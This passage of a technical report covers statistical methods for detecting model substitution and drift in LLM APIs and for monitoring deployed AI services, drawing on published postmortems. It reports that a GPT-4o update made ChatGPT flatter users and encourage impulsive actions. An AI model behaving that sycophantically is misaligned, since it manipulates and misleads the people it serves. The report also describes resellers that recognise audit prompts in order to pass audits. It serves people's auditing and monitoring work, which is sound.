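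Only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. A provider could also recognise the prompt "x" and keep answering it with the old model.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes that requires only the output token. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability.

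Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises the model's raw score for one of them by 0.01. With only these two candidates, its probability at temperature $T$ becomes $1/(1+e^{-0.01/T})$. At a temperature of 1 this is 50.25%, which is very hard to distinguish from 50%. At 0.01 it is 73%, and at 0.001 it is 99.995%, so the model now gives almost only that token instead of an even mix of the two. If one token had already been well ahead, the model would have given that token before and after the update. The paper proves that, in general, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change disappears if one token leads and grows without limit if two or more are tied, except for rare changes that leave the tie intact.

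Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and random variation on the server make them common enough to find. To find border inputs, the auditor sends random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. This search found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline and collects three new answers to each at every check.

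Three answers to one prompt would not be enough to detect a change, because all three match a quarter of the time by chance if both tokens are still equally likely. With five prompts, chance alone would produce three matching answers on every prompt only about once in 1,000 checks. A change that breaks all the ties would produce that result every time.

On an extended version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 at a cost of $67. Log-probability tracking was slightly more accurate where log-probabilities were available.

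In 23 days of daily checks on 53 live endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter model on January 29. This confirmation is better evidence than any of the 37 earlier detections had, but it covers only one of the eight changes. Because that change was large, it doesn't show how well the method detects subtle updates on live endpoints.

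### Harmless differences between honest providers

A test sensitive enough to detect a single fine-tuning step may also detect a change of graphics card. Honest providers also differ in their sampling settings, penalties for repeated words and default instructions, often without documenting them. A null hypothesis of an exact match with one reference copy is therefore false for many honest providers.

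*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for partial substitution, where a provider sends some requests to a cheaper model. It uses a composite null hypothesis, which is true if the responses match the claimed model under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, the number depending on the model and the type of request. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls partial substitution "dilution" and writes the resulting distribution as a mixture of the advertised model's distribution and the substitute's.

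The method relies on a difference between the two cases. A legitimate setting tends to shift all the responses together, while a substitute adds individual responses that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and follows three steps:

1. Score each response by how surprising its tokens are under the claimed model. With $s_t$ for a token's negative log-probability at temperature $T$, $H_t$ for the entropy at that position and $\sigma_t^2$ for the variance of $s_t$ when the claimed model picks the token, the score is
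$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$
2. Choose the single temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up as nearly as possible to zero. This removes most of the shift that a legitimate setting causes.
3. Count the responses that still score above 3, and flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. The threshold is high enough for each configuration on the list to exceed it in at most 5% of simulated audits.

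If the scores followed a normal distribution, an average of about 0.3 responses in a set of 200 honest ones would score above 3. The actual thresholds were between 5 and 8, because some legitimate settings still produce unusual responses after the temperature adjustment. At a substitution rate of 10%, about 20 responses come from the substitute, and several of them must look unusual for the audit to succeed.

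Mei and colleagues tested endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it with short and long responses. The highest false alarm rate per audit on the 26 ordinary honest endpoints was 6.9%, within the 10% limit they had set. With 200 requests, the audit had at least 69% power to detect 10% substitution in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and used two to eight minutes of graphics processor time.

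The composite null reduces the power of other tests. Mei and colleagues recalibrated Model Equality Testing and a rank-based test on the same list of configurations. The rank-based test, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, compares each response with about 100 from a local reference model. With 200 short responses, neither test had any power to detect 10% substitution. But leaving configurations out causes false alarms. Without the five settings that included penalties for repetition, API-TAIL flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits.

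API-TAIL was weakest at detecting the previous Qwen release, the substitute most like the claimed model. With short responses and 10% substitution, its power was 33% or 42%, depending on who hosted the substitute. With long responses from the developer's own platform, its power was zero at 10% substitution and only 7% at 25%. The audit also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

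The only evidence that the 26 endpoints served the models they claimed to serve was their documentation and a short test of their settings. If one had secretly substituted another model and the audit had not flagged it, the researchers would have counted the result as a success. They also simulated substitution by mixing another model's responses with those of the claimed model. A real provider might send only easy questions to a cheaper model, and its answers to those would be harder to distinguish from the claimed model's.

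Some resellers may also try to recognise audits. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) considers a reseller that sends suspected test prompts to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Its method tests each prompt separately and combines the p-values so that a few very small ones dominate the result. For example, one p-value of 0.0001 and 49 of 0.5 give a combined value of 0.005. This helps only if the reseller misses some of the test prompts.

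*KBF* (2026), which tests models on questions at the edge of their knowledge, reports detecting all 155 full substitutions and raising no false alarms on 16 unchanged endpoints. Because 16 is a small sample, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

| Audit | What the auditor needs | Responses per check | Differences it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text and a reference sample | 250 in the main tests | 16-bit or 32-bit weights |
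| Behavioural-shift audit | Text from both versions and a behaviour score | About 100 to several thousand | Score changes up to $\varepsilon$ |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 24 on live endpoints | Changes that are small or usual for the endpoint |
| Border inputs | One output token | 15 | Those that leave the ties intact |
| API-TAIL | Text and the claimed model's weights | 200 | A list of 16 to 19 configurations |

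### Why a detected difference may not matter

A small p-value doesn't mean that a difference is large or important. With about 315,000 responses from each version, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 2.1%, which the shop would probably ignore. Tests that use log-probabilities or border inputs can detect similarly trivial changes with a few requests. One of the 37 suspected changes on live endpoints changed the text of the tokens but not their probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues attribute it to a superficial change in the software that converts tokens to text.

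Even a large difference can be hard to interpret. The first version of the ChatGPT study tested only prime numbers, so the right answer was always "yes". AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". It concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that neither version could test whether a number was prime.

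Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites, which produced the 84% and 51% reported above. A model that always guesses "prime" would score 50% on that set, so the March version must have recognised many composites. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. AI as Normal Technology had excluded composites with a factor below 30, which make up about 95% of the composites in the range Chen and colleagues sampled. The March version could apparently recognise an even number or a multiple of five, but not the product of two large primes. James Zou, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

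How much a change matters also depends on how people use the model. The study found that the June version of GPT-4 produced less code that ran directly, partly because it added text around the code. AI as Normal Technology objected that the researchers hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct. A programmer can easily delete the extra text, but a product that runs the model's output automatically would fail.

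The distance between two models' output distributions is only loosely related to the difference in their quality. Across pairs of endpoints and reference versions, Gao and colleagues found that the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in the difference in accuracy on programming problems. Some pairs had a large MMD even though both models solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because the models failed in different ways.

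An auditor can focus the test on the changes that matter by choosing a different kernel. If $k$ depends only on whether an answer passes an automatic check, the MMD measures a difference in accuracy. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools an agent chooses instead of the text it writes. For the shop, a switch from checking an order to issuing a refund matters more than a new greeting. The narrower test will miss any change that doesn't affect its kernel.

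A cheap, sensitive audit is therefore most useful for triggering a second test that measures the size of the change on the operator's own tasks. Suppose an audit flags the shop's model, and the staff replay 400 old refund requests with known answers. The old version got 380 right and the new one gets 376, with ten requests that only the old version got right and six that only the new one did. The estimated loss is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of three points to a gain of one. If the shop can accept a three-point loss on refunds, the refund results give it no reason to reject the update, however small the p-value in the original audit.

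## Observation of services in use

An operator who monitors real traffic has to work with whatever prompts users send, rather than the fixed set an auditor would use, and usually does not know the correct answers. Evidence about this kind of monitoring comes mainly from one study of clinical notes and from developers' accounts of faults their own checks missed.

### A gambler who learns what to bet on

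Most monitors need a score chosen in advance. A narrow score, such as the refusal rate, reacts quickly to one kind of change and misses others. A broad one, such as the distance from an average embedding, covers more kinds of change but reacts more slowly to each. Zhou and colleagues instead let a gambler learn the score from the stream. Before each new observation, the gambler does three things:

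1. Consider the possible ways of splitting the stream so far into an earlier and a later part, and choose the split at which the average embeddings differ most, allowing for the length of the parts.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell the later part from the earlier one. Its output $f_t$, between 0 and 1, is the new score.
3. Bet that the next observation $X_t$ will score higher than a calibration set $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ collected before any change.

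The gambler's wealth follows the recursion of an e-detector, the restarted betting scheme that guarantees an average run length:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})\left(1 + \lambda\left[f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i)\right]\right), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

Zhou and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 0.5. If the new observation scores 0.9 and the calibration examples average 0.4, the bet multiplies the wealth by 1.25. With a steady difference of 0.2, the wealth would pass a threshold of 300 after 60 observations, though it takes longer when scores vary.

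If nothing has changed, the split is arbitrary and the classifier has learned only noise. The next observation then scores no higher on average than the calibration examples, so the gambler gains nothing from the search. This works only if the classifier never trains on the calibration set. Otherwise it could learn to give those examples low scores, and ordinary new observations would look unusual.

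The proof holds only for a large calibration set, but in simulations where nothing changed, 30 examples were enough to achieve the promised average run length. With ten examples, the average run length fell short only at the longest target, 10,000 observations. These results are averages over many calibration sets, so an operator with one unlucky set of 30 could see more false alarms.

The gambler can also use yes/no questions instead of embeddings. GPT-4.1 mini lists key phrases in each observation, and a program groups them into topics and finds those whose frequency has shifted. The language model then turns these topics into questions and answers them for every observation. The classifier uses the answers to at most four questions. An ensemble averages the wealth of the embedding gambler and the question gambler, which preserves the guarantee.

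Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on changes they had introduced themselves. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The question gambler detected this faster than every monitor except one that was given the true direction of the change, and it was only slightly slower than that one. A fixed monitor given a written description of the change was surprisingly slow. In two streams of bird photographs, one with more yellow bills and one with more white crowns, the ensemble was fastest and the question gambler second. For white crowns, some of the learned questions were about dark heads, which works equally well for detection.

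### Clinical notes before and after an update

Rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) use an AI scribe, a program that drafts consultation notes. The doctor edits and signs each draft. On February 25, 2026, the vendor updated the scribe's model to improve its performance in rheumatology, but gave no details of the changes.

Zhou and colleagues took one section, the history of the present illness, from 300 notes written in the 60 days before the update and 190 written in the 60 days after it. Each observation was the set of edits the doctor had made to that section, with three words of context around each edit. The edits therefore reflected the doctors' behaviour as well as the scribe's. There would be fewer edits if the scribe improved, but also if doctors stopped checking drafts carefully.

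Each test stream contained 100 notes from before the update and 150 from after it. The gamblers placed no bets during the first 75 notes. Counting the 30 calibration notes, the method needed 105 notes before it could start, or about three weeks of the department's output.

All the learning monitors were substantially faster than the fixed ones. The ensemble and the embedding gambler were the fastest, ahead of the question gambler. Zhou and colleagues explain that the update changed the whole structure of the drafts, which embeddings detect quickly, while questions work best when only a few attributes change.

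The questions were still useful for finding out what had changed. Over 18 streams, the gambler ended with 72 questions, which a language model sorted into three themes:

| Theme of the questions | Number | Average share of "yes" before | Average share of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded content in the draft, or its removal | 46 | 79% | 60% |
| Clinical details missing, wrong or corrected | 21 | 56% | 61% |
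| Other details missing, wrong or corrected | 5 | 51% | 67% |

Many of the rheumatologists said that the update had improved the structure of the notes, reduced unnecessary information and made details of medication more precise. Unneeded content did fall, but the evidence on medication is mixed. On one question, the share of drafts with missing or incorrect treatment details fell from 59% to 43%. On another, the share of notes in which doctors corrected errors in such things as medication orders, clinicians' names or treatment details rose from 54% to 74%. The shorter drafts may have contained more such errors, or doctors with less text to delete may have had more time for corrections.

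The percentages probably overstate the changes, because the gambler selects questions whose answers have shifted. The agreement with the doctors also comes partly from the study's design, because the researchers based the first two themes on the vendor's stated purpose and the clinicians' own reports.

The study is a replay, not a blind detection, because the researchers knew the date of the update and placed it after the period without bets. They also drew notes at random from each 60-day pool, which removed the slow trends, weekly patterns and runs of notes by the same doctor that can cause false alarms in live use. The false alarm tests used simulated data, restaurant reviews and bird photographs, not clinical notes. The 150 later notes in every stream came from the same 190, so repeating the experiment gave a more precise answer about this update but no information about others.

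The department produced about three notes a day after the update, so a delay of 50 notes would mean waiting 16 days.

The question gambler cost about $14 in model fees for a typical clinical stream. UCSF's operations team found it more useful than the embedding gambler because it suggested what to investigate. A hospital could use the ensemble to raise an alarm, then use the questions to help find the cause.

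Jean Feng, Fan Xia and two other researchers published a review of clinical AI monitoring, with recommendations, in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Zhou and colleagues, who include Feng and Xia, cite the review when they say that monitoring metrics need great care because a monitor's performance depends heavily on the metric.

### When the truth arrives late

Doctors' edits provide feedback on every note soon after the scribe writes it. Few other services get feedback so quickly. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes longer delays in other fields. Banks learn of a fraudulent card payment when the customer reports it, days or weeks later, and the outcome of a clinical prediction may take months or years to appear.

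The wait for labels adds to the detection delay. If the bank's CUSUM needs 12 days of labels and each label takes 60 days to arrive, the alarm comes 72 days after the change.

Until labels arrive, an operator can monitor the inputs and the model's scores. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, introducing changes and withholding labels for 30 to 180 days. The combined monitor detected every change in the mix of transactions. It never detected a change that affected only which transactions were fraudulent and left the transactions themselves looking the same as before. No method can detect that kind of change without labels.

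The experiment used a fraud classifier, but the shop's agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 and nobody tells the agent. Its answers about returns would be wrong, but a chart of the text would stay in control because customers ask the same questions and the agent gives the same answers as before.

Some operators instead estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. According to Solozobov, these estimates are typically too high after such a change because they rely on the confidence still being well calibrated.

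### Correcting a judge with a few human reviews

Sometimes people can establish the truth quickly but can't afford to check every output. Prediction-powered estimation combines a large number of judge verdicts with a small random sample of human ones. Let $J$ be 1 if the judge finds a fault and 0 otherwise, and let $H$ be the human verdict on the same scale. With $N$ conversations that only the judge has graded and $n$ that both have graded, the estimated fault rate is

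$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j - J_j).$$

The second term estimates the judge's average error and removes it.

Suppose the shop wants to know how often its agent leaves a customer's problem unsolved. The judge marks 360 of 1,000 conversations as unsolved, or 36%. Staff review another 100, chosen at random. The judge marks 37 of these as unsolved and the staff mark 30, so the judge's rate is seven points too high. The corrected estimate is 36% − 7% = 29%.

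The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often the judge and the staff disagree. If both mark the same 28 conversations as unsolved, the judge alone marks nine more and the staff alone mark two more. The standard error is then 3.6 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the 100 human reviews alone. Without the judge, the staff would have to review about 164 conversations to get the same precision. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the truth, the standard error would rise to 6.8 points, and the shop would do better to use the human reviews alone.

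Unlike converting the judge's rate with error rates measured on an older model, this correction gives an estimate that stays valid even if an update has changed the judge's errors, because the human reviews come from the same week as the judge's verdicts. However, the shop has to pay for new reviews every week and choose the conversations at random. If staff review only the conversations that customers complain about, the correction will be wrong.

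GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* combines this method with a confidence sequence in a simulated service. Each week for 50 weeks, a judge graded 100 conversations for hallucinations and people reviewed 20 of them. In the first simulation, the true hallucination rate stayed at 28%, below the alarm limit of 30%. A separate confidence interval for each week gave four false alarms, while the confidence sequence gave none.

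In the second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The confidence sequence did not raise an alarm until week 38, when the true rate was about 55%, even though it was set to allow a 30% chance of ever giving a false alarm instead of the usual 5%. It was slow partly because it tracks the average since launch, which the low rates in the early weeks held down, and because twenty reviews a week provide little information. The weekly intervals gave their first alarm in week 10, before anything had changed. Each simulation was run only once, so the exact weeks mean little.

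### Faults that users noticed first

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the causes. One was a bug that, from August 5, sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to how traffic was distributed on August 29 increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

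Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported.

A chart of average quality would have been slow to show the problem at first. Suppose a judge passes 90% of normal answers but only 60% of those from the wrong servers. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls from 90% to 89.76%. Detecting that drop with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate takes about 97,000 graded answers. When 16% of requests are misrouted, about 270 are enough.

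If the operator had charted each type of server separately, 13 answers from the wrong servers would have been enough to detect the problem. Counting the short requests that arrived at the long-input servers would have been simpler still and needed no judge. Both charts require somebody to think of separating the servers by type beforehand.

Another bug, introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic identified it and reversed the change on September 2. Such characters are normally very rare in English conversations, so charting their count would probably have revealed the problem sooner. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The remaining bug sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. It depended on factors such as how many requests the server processed together,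 so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

OpenAI's developers had a similar experience with Codex, the company's coding agent. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that public complaints increased while the team's own use and main product metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem. The team found no single large fault, but several smaller ones:

- Some older hardware performed slightly worse.
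- A growing share of sessions filled the model's available context, so the software replaced the conversation with a summary. Performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose.
- A bug made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

The share of sessions with a summary and the response time are both easy to chart. The share was rising, and response time had improved even as users complained that tasks took longer. In some sessions, the agent was retrying tasks with ever longer time limits. A chart of task completion time would have been closer to what users experienced.

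In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, again noticed a decline before the company's evaluations showed it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes. The last column of the table is an inference from the update's descriptions.

| Change | In effect | Scores likely to have moved |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Response time and tokens per task, which fell as intended |
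| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Requests that could not reuse stored computations |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 to April 20 | Message length, which fell as intended |

Charts of cost and length would have raised alarms for two of these changes, but staff would have expected the alarms and probably dismissed them. Reuse of stored computations was a better measure to chart. Anthropic believes that the bug prevented this reuse and so caused the separate complaints that users were reaching their limits too soon.

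The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in performance. If that means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, detecting it with 80% power would take about 3,000 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks. The delay hurt Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

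### Changes that the usual scores did not show

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the evaluations before release had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update. Two days later the problem was clear, and on April 28 the company began to restore the earlier version.

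A chart of user approval would probably have shown an improvement. The update had also introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so they were a poor independent check. A judge's daily sycophancy grade would have been a better measure, but OpenAI had no such evaluation in its release process at the time and has since decided to add one.

Some changes are harder to anticipate. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The change was gradual and came without the drop in evaluation scores that usually reveals a fault, and it became hard to miss only over several generations of models. Training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded such metaphors.

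According to OpenAI figures in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. A simple word count for each personality would have shown the change, but nobody had a reason to track that word. A gambler that proposes its own questions might have found the habit if it was common enough to appear in the sample.

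### How little field evidence exists

Very little published evidence shows how statistical monitors perform in live services. The UCSF study replays one update in one department. The four postmortems on Claude, Codex and GPT-4o describe no control chart, sequential test or measured false alarm rate, so they are not evidence that these methods fail. The scores that might have revealed each fault are also much easier to identify in hindsight.

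The postmortems are also a selective sample. Companies have more reason to publish an account of a fault that customers have already noticed than of one that a monitor caught within an hour. Faults that nobody noticed don't appear.

A better study would run a monitor on live traffic for many months, with its limits fixed in advance. Staff would record what they found after every alarm, and reviewers unaware of the alarms would check random samples for changes the monitor missed. Nobody appears to have published such a study of a language-model service.
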